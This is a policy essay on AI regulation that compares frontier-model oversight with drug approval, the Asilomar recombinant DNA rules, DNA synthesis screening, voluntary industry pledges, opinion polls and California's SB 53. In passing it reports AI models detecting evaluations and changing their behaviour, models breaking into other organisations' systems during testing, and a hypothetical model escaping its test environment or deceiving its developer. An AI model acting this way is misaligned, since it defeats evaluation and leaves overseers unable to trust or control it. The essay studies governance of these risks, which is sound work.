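*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider requiring approval for frontier AI models. The main attraction is that the developer would have to show that a model is safe enough, and could not release it while the regulator was undecided. But when a regulator delays a good drug, some patients go without it, and they are much harder to identify than the people harmed by a bad one. A slow AI regulator would cause similar, hard-to-see harm.

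The drug system also shows that a regulator can rely on evidence that a company produced and paid for. Companies run the trials, but FDA staff can examine the data and inspect the trial sites. An AI developer could similarly run its own safety tests while a regulator checked the records and repeated some of the tests. If developers also had to register important tests before running them, outsiders would notice when a result was missing. The history of ClinicalTrials.gov suggests that a registration law should make clear which models and tests it covers, and that officials should be willing to impose its fines.

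Other parts of the drug system would be much harder to copy. Researchers testing a drug for high blood pressure can agree beforehand to count strokes and heart attacks. No comparable agreement exists on what to count for a model that writes software, comforts lonely people and answers questions about chemistry. Rost notes that recent AI models can also detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, which a drug cannot do.

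A tablet contains the same molecule from year to year, but developers keep updating their AI models, and customers connect them to new tools. The FDA partly addresses this for medical devices that use AI by letting manufacturers set out planned changes in advance. Rost rates the accountability of this system as strong. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 such devices, mostly narrow tools for radiology, but none that used generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Rost leaves open whether the agency's methods would work for generative AI, because its outputs are so hard to validate.

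Approval before sale might also come too late for AI, because several of the break-ins of 2026 happened while developers were still testing their models. Drug law guards against the equivalent danger by requiring a company to submit its plans to the FDA before first testing a new drug on people. An AI regulator would likewise need some authority over training and internal testing, where it would depend even more on what the developer chose to tell it.

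## Biotechnology: from the Asilomar moratorium to company ethics boards

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, for example by inserting a virus's gene into a bacterium. Some worried that such a bacterium might escape and cause disease. No law dealt specifically with this recombinant DNA research, so biologists had to decide how to control laboratory experiments, and not only finished products. They suspended the experiments that worried them most and wrote rules for the rest.

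### The moratorium and the Asilomar meeting

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but shelved the experiment after colleagues objected. In April 1974, Berg and a small group of scientists met at MIT and agreed to ask other laboratories to hold back too. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they singled out experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

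Their letter appeared in *Science* that July. Many scientists protested, and nobody could punish a laboratory that carried on. Even so, every laboratory observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that the ban covered only a few kinds of experiment and that the letter called for an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do next.

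The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) counts 155 participants, of whom 134 came from research, government and industry and 21 were journalists. The organisers invited people who were doing or considering the research, experts on its hazards, and others chosen by the session chairs. Green, in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*, recalls being one of only five invited nonscientists. Although the organisers admitted the press, they published no proceedings and proposed that the National Academy of Sciences forbid copying of the tapes.

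Four of the five subjects on the Asilomar programme were scientific, and the fifth covered ethical and legal concerns. David Baltimore, a virologist and one of the organisers, told participants at the start that they would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic alteration of human beings. That left the question of how to keep dangerous organisms inside the laboratory.

Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they would enter through airlocks and shower on leaving, and the laboratory would filter or burn its exhaust air. Scientists would also use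 weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The participants wanted to defer a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

The organisers had also drafted a section on monitoring whether laboratories complied. The participants never discussed it, so the organisers dropped it from the published statement and sent the Academy a separate outline of a monitoring system. Asilomar therefore produced unusually specific rules but no agreement on who would enforce them.

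### The guidelines, Cambridge and Congress

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, provided some enforcement. On 23 June 1976 it issued guidelines that prohibited certain experiments and set containment levels for others. Universities had to set up committees to review their own researchers' plans, and could lose grants if they ignored the rules. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) note in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that the guidelines still call for such committees.

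A company that took no NIH money could disregard all of this. Genentech, which planned to sell medicines made with recombinant DNA, had opened two months earlier. One of its founders, Herbert Boyer, had signed the 1974 letter.

On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build for moderate-risk experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, did not think scientists should settle the matter alone. The council asked Harvard and MIT to suspend the riskier work and appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. They included a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. After months of hearing scientists on both sides, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required. The council made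 this advice law for everyone in the city, including private companies.

Some members of Congress wanted rules that would bind companies across the country. In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate the research, while Representative Paul Rogers sponsored a milder bill. Many biologists lobbied against strict regulation, and universities wanted any federal law to override tougher local rules like those in Cambridge. New experiments also suggested that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that autumn, and further attempts to pass a law failed in 1978. The NIH began to relax its guidelines, and in 1980 it set up a voluntary compliance scheme for companies.

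### Restraint or control?

Many scientists remember Asilomar as a success. Researchers in a competitive field gave up experiments they wanted to do and then accepted rules that slowed them down. They had said that precautions should start strict and change with the evidence, and the NIH did later loosen its rules. The local committees they helped create have lasted for half a century. The scientists also drew attention to a danger that few outsiders had heard of, which would be hard to explain if they had cared only about their freedom.

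Critics such as the historian Susan Wright and Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge review board, argue that the scientists kept control by defining the danger narrowly. Biologists are the obvious people to ask whether a bacterium can survive outside a laboratory, but they have no special authority to decide who should alter living things, or for whose profit. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* quotes Berg's warning, taken from Wright's work, that if the recommendations looked self-serving, "we will run the risk of having standards imposed". The critics' account explains the guest list and the excluded topics better than the admirers' does. It also explains why scientists who had called for caution in 1974 might resist legislation three years later.

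Berg's remark gives some support to both sides. He wanted to avoid outside regulation, but concluded that the scientists "must start high and work down", so the threat of a law seems to have made their own rules stricter. The narrow agenda also had a practical advantage, because an inspector can't check whether research serves humanity but can check whether a laboratory has an airlock.

It is less clear that Asilomar kept Congress from acting. The guidelines may have reassured legislators, which would make this a case of political preemption, but lobbying and the new evidence about risk are other possible explanations. Private firms were exempt because the NIH had power over its grant holders but not over companies. Scientists did not create that gap, but those who fought the bills helped keep it open.

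Cambridge is the best evidence that a wider debate was possible. Residents without scientific training listened to experts, allowed the research and extended the rules to companies that the NIH could not regulate. But the council could hold its hearings partly because Berg and the other signatories had published their worries. That gave outsiders the information they needed to demand a say, even though the scientists invited very few outsiders to Asilomar.

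J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the governance of science, wrote in *Science* for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting that self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but has ultimately "engendered reactive distrust", according to an excerpt published by the Center for Genetics and Society. This is plausible, but later controversies over genetically modified crops and embryo research had causes of their own, so it is hard to say how much distrust began at Asilomar. *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay on gene editing that Hurlbut co-wrote for Issues in Science and Technology, calls the idealised version of the meeting "Asilomar-in-memory" and warns against using it as a model.

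### Geron's ethics board

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any tissue in the body, but researchers originally had to destroy a human embryo to obtain them. The US government did not fund this research in the 1990s, so the rules attached to federal grants did not apply to it. Geron, a Californian biotechnology company, paid for the research at three universities.

In 1998 Geron's vice president of research, Thomas Okarma, set up an ethics advisory board. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Geron Corporation and the Role of Ethics Advice* explains that executives expected a public controversy, and that senior managers suggested an external evaluation of the research's methods and goals. By then the project was well under way, so the board could influence how Geron continued it but had no part in the decision to begin. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *stem cells ethics patents and politics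 biotech roundtable*, Geron's patent lawyer, David Earp, dates the company's efforts to 1995.

The members, mostly theologians and ethicists, published their conclusions the following March in *Research with Human Embryonic Stem Cells* (Lebacqz, Mendiola and colleagues, 1999). They agreed unanimously that scientists could do the research ethically under certain conditions, including informed consent from the couples who donated embryos and approval by an independent ethics advisory board.

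Geron's ethics board published its reasoning about embryos in a bioethics journal, where other scholars could attack it. This was much more open than anything DeepMind's secret ethics board did. But readers could not tell from the publication whether Geron met the board's conditions. To find out, someone would have had to inspect consent forms and laboratory records and be free to report a breach.

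The board's unanimity is also less impressive than it sounds. Americans had been arguing about embryo research for about 25 years, and many believed that destroying an embryo was always wrong, so a panel that represented the public would almost certainly have split. Carl Elliott included company panels like this one in his criticism. Geron's advisers may have reached their view independently, but a company that picks its own board can choose people who are unlikely to reject its central project.

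### DNA makers who asked for a law

Companies that make synthetic DNA have regulated themselves since the 2000s, and several of them now want the government to make the rules compulsory. A customer sends a genetic sequence over the internet, and the company makes the DNA and mails it. In 2002 scientists showed that they could build a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a short, harmless fragment of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London.

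Seven firms formed a consortium that summer. Epstein and colleagues write that the firms, which had disliked a badly drafted law on smallpox, wanted to prevent misuse and lobby for sensible regulation. The consortium relied on volunteers and became inactive. In 2009 a German-led group prepared a code under which experts would review suspicious orders. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed a faster, cheaper check done only by computer, but withdrew it within months after critics called it less effective. That November five companies with about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity agreed to a common protocol that included expert review (International Gene Synthesis Consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*).

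In this case, rivals and critics stopped the standard from falling, but price competition still gives suppliers a reason to lower it. If expert review adds $15 to the average order, a supplier that skips it can charge $15 less, and most customers have nothing to hide and will take the cheaper offer. As DNA becomes cheaper to make, the cost of review accounts for a larger share of the price. Responsible companies therefore have a commercial as well as a public-spirited reason to want a law that binds their competitors.

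Outside tests also gave reason to doubt the voluntary system. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to provide disguised fragments from which a skilled person could reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of the 38 were members of the consortium. The consortium replied that suppliers knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened them correctly. This is a reasonable defence of how they vetted the customer, but a criminal might also order through a respected institution.

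In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to make screening of nucleic acid synthesis mandatory, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The chair of the gene synthesis consortium's board also signed. The letter, reprinted in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), favours a consistent national standard but encourages states to consider their own requirements. It does not ask Congress to override state requirements in the way the 1965 cigarette law did. By contrast, a Maryland technology trade group opposed a state screening bill in 2021, arguing that only federal rules would prevent requirements from differing between states.

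These requests are evidence of what the companies want, but only weak evidence of self-sacrifice. The manufacturers who signed already screen orders, so a law would cost them less than it would cost their competitors. The AI executives asked for a law that would mainly bind another industry. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that compliance is easier for large suppliers and that regulation could entrench them. They suggest public technical standards and a market in screening services, so that small firms don't have to build their own systems. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) likewise argues that uniform standards can prevent regulatory capture.

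The Biden administration wrote a rule under which federally funded researchers would buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they screened orders. President Trump rescinded it in May 2025 and ordered that it be replaced within about three months. The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

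Under the new policy, suppliers must run every order of 50 or more genetic letters through software that a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has verified. They must check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must not run jobs that the software has not cleared. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

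The policy still covers only people who take federal research money, so half a century after the NIH guidelines, a privately funded laboratory can again legally do work that a grant holder may not. Mehta and Hopkins describe the situation in other countries.

| Where | Rule | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US, federally funded life scientists | Buy only from certified suppliers | Issued; in full force from October 2027 |
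| US, everyone else | No general duty to screen | Bills before both houses of Congress |
| European Union | Suppliers must screen, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance for suppliers and customers | Voluntary |
| New Zealand | Suppliers must screen | Bill stalled |

Biosecurity researchers have found other gaps in the American policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, describes Esvelt's concern that a terrorist could order many pieces of DNA shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the DNA printers that laboratories already own, because the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to take them back. NIST also has little time to write its standards and no assurance of funding for the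 work.

### Asilomar and AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, brought AI researchers to the same conference centre. They agreed on 23 Asilomar AI Principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of participants supported. One principle is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The signatories did not suspend any research or set levels of precaution that an inspector could check. In these respects the principles resemble the Rome Call more than the 1975 statement.

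The institute did ask for a moratorium in March 2023, when it called on laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading developer paused. Berg's group had an easier task because it was asking a fairly small number of scientists, most of them at universities, to postpone a few experiments. Anyone who ignored the request would have had trouble publishing the results. Frontier developers have investors and paying customers, and they can keep the results of a training run to themselves.

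The NIH's method of enforcement would also be hard to apply to AI. It could enforce its guidelines because most of the biologists concerned depended on its grants. Frontier developers raise money privately, so an AI rule attached to research funding would bind university scientists but not the companies that build the most powerful models.

Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for a four-day meeting on the future of biotechnology. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reports that 300 people from six continents attended, and warns that AI could make it easier for states or other groups to turn new biological techniques into weapons. Drew Endy, a Stanford biologist who organised the meeting with the historian Luis Campos, later welcomed the November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA as real progress because screening was no longer just voluntary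 and someone would now verify it.

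## Do voluntary measures reduce the demand for law?

DNA screening became compulsory for federally funded American scientists in November 2026, 17 years after the largest manufacturers had agreed to screen orders voluntarily. The voluntary scheme may have delayed the rule by making it seem less urgent, or it may have helped by giving officials something to copy. The history fits both explanations, because we can't observe what would have happened without the scheme.

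The critic's argument, that voluntary measures preempt laws politically, has four premises:

1. People notice that companies have taken a voluntary measure.
2. They conclude that the companies are handling the problem.
3. They therefore want a law less.
4. Lawmakers respond by not passing one.

Experiments can test most of this. Researchers can tell some people about a voluntary measure, tell others nothing, and compare how much the two groups want a law. But a measure the public never notices might still reassure lawmakers.

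### Why a weak measure can be enough

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explained how companies can preempt a law in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Citizens who want a law have to learn about the issue, organise and lobby, which takes time and money. Companies can therefore prevent a campaign without giving citizens everything the law would.

Suppose a law requiring audits of AI models would be worth 10 to a group of citizens, and campaigning for it would cost them 4. If developers do nothing, the citizens campaign and end up 6 ahead. If developers voluntarily arrange audits worth 7, the law would add only 3, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the citizens don't campaign. Any voluntary measure worth more than 6 would have the same effect.

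The more a campaign costs, the weaker the measure can be and still deter it. If the campaign costs 8, audits worth just over 2 are enough. Doubt about the outcome has a similar effect. If the campaign costs 4 but has only an even chance of success, audits worth just over 2 are again enough, because the expected gain is half of slightly less than 8, which is below the cost of 4.

Federal preemption of state AI laws can make it easier for developers to head off legislation with voluntary pledges. If Congress barred states from regulating AI, supporters of an audit law would have to campaign in Washington instead of starting with a sympathetic state legislature. That would probably cost more, so a weaker pledge could be enough to stop them.

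Citizens can gain from this. In the first example, they get slightly more than 6 without campaigning, compared with exactly 6 if they campaign. Developers gain too if voluntary audits cost them less than the law would. Maxwell and colleagues showed when self-regulation leaves everyone better off, once the costs of political action are included. They also found that a greater threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, led American companies to release fewer toxic chemicals. Companies seem to offer more when citizens are already organised.

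However, citizens gain only if they judge the measure correctly and it lasts. If audits that look worth 7 are really worth 1, citizens have given up a net gain of 6 for a gain of 1. If developers drop the audits two years later, citizens must campaign later, perhaps after the politicians who would have helped them have left office. For this reason, Anthropic's promise to pause development, made in 2023 and withdrawn in 2026, would have been a poor substitute for a law. The people who decide whether to campaign may also differ from the people the law would protect. An advocacy group might be satisfied with audits that do nothing for a translator who is losing work.

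### Experiments on environmental pledges

The best evidence on whether voluntary measures reduce support for regulation comes from environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, used experiments to test how three groups that demand environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) responded to voluntary programmes in which companies restrained their own behaviour.

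Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

An industry could thus gain politically from a fairly weak promise, especially if every company made it. Some drop in support for a law is reasonable, since a law adds less when companies have already fixed part of the problem. But a law could presumably still do a good deal that a modest programme does not, and people who stop asking for the law give up those benefits.

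These results suggest that a joint pledge by AI developers would reduce demand for law more than one company's safety framework would. The White House accord of September 2026 has only six signatories, whereas Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the 2023 commitments. But the six include most of the leading American developers, so the public might regard the accord as industry-wide. People who think of the industry as global may not, because no Chinese developer signed.

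Later experiments found little sign of this effect. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill reported two studies with more than 2,800 participants recruited to resemble the US population. ESG, short for environmental, social and governance, is a common label for companies' voluntary efforts.

In their first study, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste. Some also read that the company supported or opposed a bill on returning plastic bottles for a deposit. Coca-Cola has done both in different places, so the researchers did not have to deceive anyone. The pledges made participants think better of the company's morality and credibility, but had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. They also did not make participants meaningfully more likely to follow Coca-Cola's advice on the bill.

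Kim and colleagues then designed a second study to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose a less familiar problem, the harm neonicotinoid insecticides do to bees, which had produced the largest effects in the earlier research. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to limit the insecticides, with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Everyone also read arguments against regulation, so that opposing it would feel acceptable.

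Support for regulation was slightly higher among people who had read about Walmart's efforts than among people who had not, by about 3 points out of 100. When the researchers compared the same people's answers with and without the information, the difference was about 5 points. Participants who learned of the efforts were more likely to think that companies were already fixing the problem, and people who thought so wanted regulation less. But participants who learned of the efforts also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose regulation, and people who thought that wanted regulation more. This supports the premise that voluntary measures reassure people, but weakens the inference that reassured people want less law.

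### Why the experiments disagree

The findings disagree partly because Kim and colleagues studied single companies, Coca-Cola and Walmart, whereas Malhotra and colleagues had found the strongest effects when a whole industry took part. But Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test of industry-wide action and found no effect in their full sample. Among participants who had correctly taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, and the drop was only marginally significant.

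Several things could explain this. By the time of the second project, companies' environmental programmes were in the news so often that participants may have assumed they existed and learned little from reading about one. The replication also asked each participant for an opinion more than once, and people may try to keep their answers consistent. Or the original estimate may have been too high. For ordinary voters, it seems safest to expect a small effect that depends on the circumstances.

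Kim and colleagues studied only the general public, not activists. They note that their results don't show whether voluntary efforts persuade activists to put pressure on companies instead of seeking regulation, or make companies more credible when they lobby regulators directly. Their results are therefore not a failed replication of the effect that Malhotra and colleagues found among activists. That effect may also matter more for legislation than any effect on the general public, because activists organise the campaigns in Maxwell and colleagues' model. If activists lose interest, a law may fail even while most voters still say they want it.

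Critics can also undo the reassurance that voluntary measures provide. Dennis Kolcava's experimental research on greenwashing, the environmental counterpart of ethics washing, suggests that public accusations of it can increase support for government regulation. A hollow pledge is therefore a political risk for an industry, but only if someone can find out that it is hollow. Critics need evidence to be convincing, and AI developers control much of the evidence about their own models.

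### Officials and inspectors

Voluntary measures can also reduce oversight under existing laws. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency ran the 33/50 programme, in which companies volunteered to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam found in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (2008) that participating firms received fewer inspections.

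An agency with few inspectors may be right to inspect participants in a voluntary program less often if they really are cleaner, but it will then have fewer chances to discover that one has stopped trying. An AI regulator with a small staff would face the same choice over a developer that publishes a long safety framework. The framework would help the regulator use its time well if it checked the developer's work before relaxing inspections, but not if it accepted an impressive document in place of that check.

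The officials in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues also became less supportive of regulation, though survey answers may differ from how people vote or spend a budget. These findings make it plausible that voluntary measures influence government without first changing public opinion. Companies can also lobby officials directly, which most voters never see.

### What people want for AI

Unlike bee-killing insecticides, AI is something most people already have an opinion about. They generally want the government involved, although the size of the majority depends a good deal on the question.

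In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals whose features varied at random, so that the researchers could estimate how much each feature influenced the choice. The three features were whether the "actors developing the proposed regulation" would be "government authorities" or "technology firms", whether the regulation would promote safety or innovation, and whether it would be national or international.

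Participants preferred government authorities to technology firms by only about 3 percentage points, but preferred safety to innovation by 12. Those in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Across all countries, participants had no clear preference about who should write rules for AI in the workplace, but favoured governments for policing and warfare.

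The effects roughly add up, which implies that a proposal by technology firms to protect people would come out about 9 points ahead of one by governments to promote innovation. A company that convinces people it puts safety first might overcome much of their preference for government. But the experiment did not describe an actual pledge, and the technology firms' proposals were still for "regulation", which participants may have imagined as binding.

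American polls that ask people to choose directly between companies and government show larger gaps. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, a large majority preferred government-led safety standards. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults a week later for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). In April, it had published *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), for which it asked 2,840 registered voters a different question.

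| Question | Companies | Government | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should lead on safety standards? (AI Policy Institute, June) | 24% | 62% | 14% not sure |
| Should government review of advanced models be voluntary or required? (AI Policy Institute, June) | 22% voluntary | 65% required | 14% not sure |
| Who should have the final say in safety disputes? (Verasight, June) | 15% | 49% | 35% not sure |
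| Who should be primarily responsible for AI safety? (Verasight, April) | 43% | 28% | 26% an independent body, 4% other |

The wording of the first question probably favored the government option. Under the company option, AI companies would "develop and follow their own safety standards" and judge for themselves whether they met them. Under the government option, the government "would set clear safety standards" and evaluate compliance. Only the government's standards were described as clear, and few people would choose unclear ones. Earlier questions in the survey had also mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. However, the company option accurately describes most developers' safety frameworks, so people who disliked it were rejecting an existing practice.

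The institute, a think tank that polls the public on AI to inform policymakers, published these results as *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a title that suggests it welcomed them. It drew its sample from opt-in online panels and weighted the answers to match the electorate. It also published the full wording of its questions, so readers can check them for slant.

Verasight paid for its June survey itself, according to *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). No AI company was a client for this work, but a firm that sells surveys benefits from publishing results that attract attention. Verasight asked whether the government should have the final say in disputes "even if AI companies disagree", or whether companies should, "since they understand the technology better than regulators". The question presented both positions fairly, and far more people were unsure than in the institute's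 poll.

Elsewhere in the survey, 89% supported making companies publish their safety test results, 89% supported independent review before release, and 81% would let the federal government block a risky system. These questions had no "not sure" option, so some people without a firm opinion may have said they were in favor.

Of the voters Verasight polled in April, 43% gave companies primary responsibility for AI safety and 57% wanted significant government regulation. These answers are compatible, because "responsible" can mean having a duty to prevent harm, and people who think companies have that duty may want someone else to enforce it. Most people would hold a carmaker responsible for building safe cars and still want the law to require seat belts. A developer that cited the 43% as support for self-regulation would be misreading it.

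Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to survey a much larger sample, 51,993 Americans, in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but one might expect a self-serving poll to make its industry look better. On the other hand, 71% wanted the government involved, which fits Anthropic's proposals for mandatory safety testing.

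Because trust in the federal government is low, people who choose it over companies may be choosing the option they distrust less. The polls provide little evidence that people have confidence in any particular agency, and independent experts might have been more popular than either government or companies if more pollsters had included them as an option.

### Have AI pledges changed public opinion?

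Many people have probably never heard of the pledges. In Verasight's June survey, 90% of adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Claude, and a person who doesn't know Claude is unlikely to know Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. During a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government, Verasight asked which of the two people trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

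People who do notice may not be reassured. Verasight asked why AI companies have proposed regulations for their own industry. Only 9% thought the companies mainly wanted to protect the public, 43% thought they mainly wanted to benefit themselves, and 15% thought both motives counted equally. The question was a little tilted against the companies, because the favourable answer required believing that they were "genuinely trying to prevent harm from AI". It was also about proposed laws, not voluntary pledges, but someone who suspects a company of using a law to block competitors will probably also suspect its promises.

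Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) shows that politics also affects such answers. Republicans chose the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9% while the Trump administration was in open conflict with the company. Some may have been judging the president more than anyone's ability to test a model.

Demand for regulation has not visibly fallen since developers began making joint pledges. In August 2023, weeks after the first White House commitments, 82% of American voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023). In University of Maryland surveys, support for letting the government audit AI programs already in use and require companies to fix any problems was 77% in 2024 and 78% more recently.

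The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked adults whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% answered "too little" in February and March 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 68% in June and July, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison is stronger than most because 1,241 people took part in both surveys. But both surveys came before the September accord, so they can't show whether it reassured anyone.

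The pledges may have reduced demand for regulation even though the polls stayed level, because other news may have increased it. Over the same period, people read about AI replacing workers and, in 2026, about models breaking into other organisations' systems. Only a comparison with people who had not heard of the pledges could separate the two effects.

Another test is whether people who trust AI companies want less regulation. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey of Americans and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions such as slowing AI development or banning advanced systems. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI "requires regulation".

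The two results may both be right, because the surveys asked about different things. In Anthropic's poll, the about 6% of respondents who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than other people did and were much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved, slightly more than the 71% of the public as a whole. Trust in companies may thus reduce support for drastic measures such as a ban without reducing support for ordinary regulation. But people who already dislike bans may also come to trust the companies that a ban would hurt, so these surveys can't show that a pledge which raised trust would change anyone's mind about policy.

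No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI pledges reduce support for AI laws. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by telling a random half of participants about the September accord and then asking everyone whether they support a bill to require independent audits. They could also vary whether participants are told that every leading developer signed, that the auditors can publish their findings, or that a developer withdrew an earlier promise. The sample should include legislators' staff and members of campaign groups as well as voters, because a bill may depend more on whether a few hundred staff and campaigners keep working on it than on a small change in the polls.

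## When pledges become law, and when companies lobby against it

Voluntary measures can also bring a law closer. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A pledge puts a workable standard in writing.
2. Lawmakers can copy that standard into a bill.
3. Companies that already meet the standard have less reason to resist the bill.
4. The law therefore passes sooner than it otherwise would.

Since developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules for frontier models. These cases help show when companies' pledges become law and when companies lobby against it.

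### California's SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed safety requirements on AI developers before release and made them liable for some harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and appointed a working group of academics and industry experts. Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

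The second premise holds for SB 53, which wrote developers' voluntary practices into law. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as a best practice. Wiener's office announced that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". Anthropic (2025), endorsing the bill, wrote that it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed. But the legislature also found that some developers reported too little to protect the public. It therefore justified the law partly by the practice that companies had established and partly by some companies' neglect of it.

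The main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how they decide that a capability is dangerous, how they protect unreleased model weights, and how they manage risks from using their own models internally. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

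Legislators added several things that a company's own framework could not provide:

- Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.
- They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
- They may not retaliate against employees responsible for safety risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the law.
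- The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Legislators weakened the bill considerably before it passed. An earlier version required yearly outside audits from 2030, a start date the California Assembly Privacy Committee said would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* reports that, to satisfy opponents, legislators later dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made assessments of internally used models confidential. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that Wiener, interviewed that November, could not recall key details of the late changes to the whistleblower provisions.

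Legislators also narrowed the definition of an incident. A loss of control over a model now counts only if it kills or injures someone. If a model escaped its test environment and spent days breaking into another company's computers, the developer might not have to report it. Reporting would still be required if the episode met one of the law's other tests, such as the one for models that deceive their developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

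The third premise is harder to judge. SB 53 met less resistance than SB 1047, according to The Decoder, which also notes that many of its requirements were already standard at large companies. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had signed the Seoul safety pledges by May 2024 and still opposed SB 1047 that year. SB 53 "does not make large developers liable for the harms of their AI models", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and it relies on disclosure instead of prescribed technical measures. Companies may have resisted SB 53 less mainly because it required less of them.

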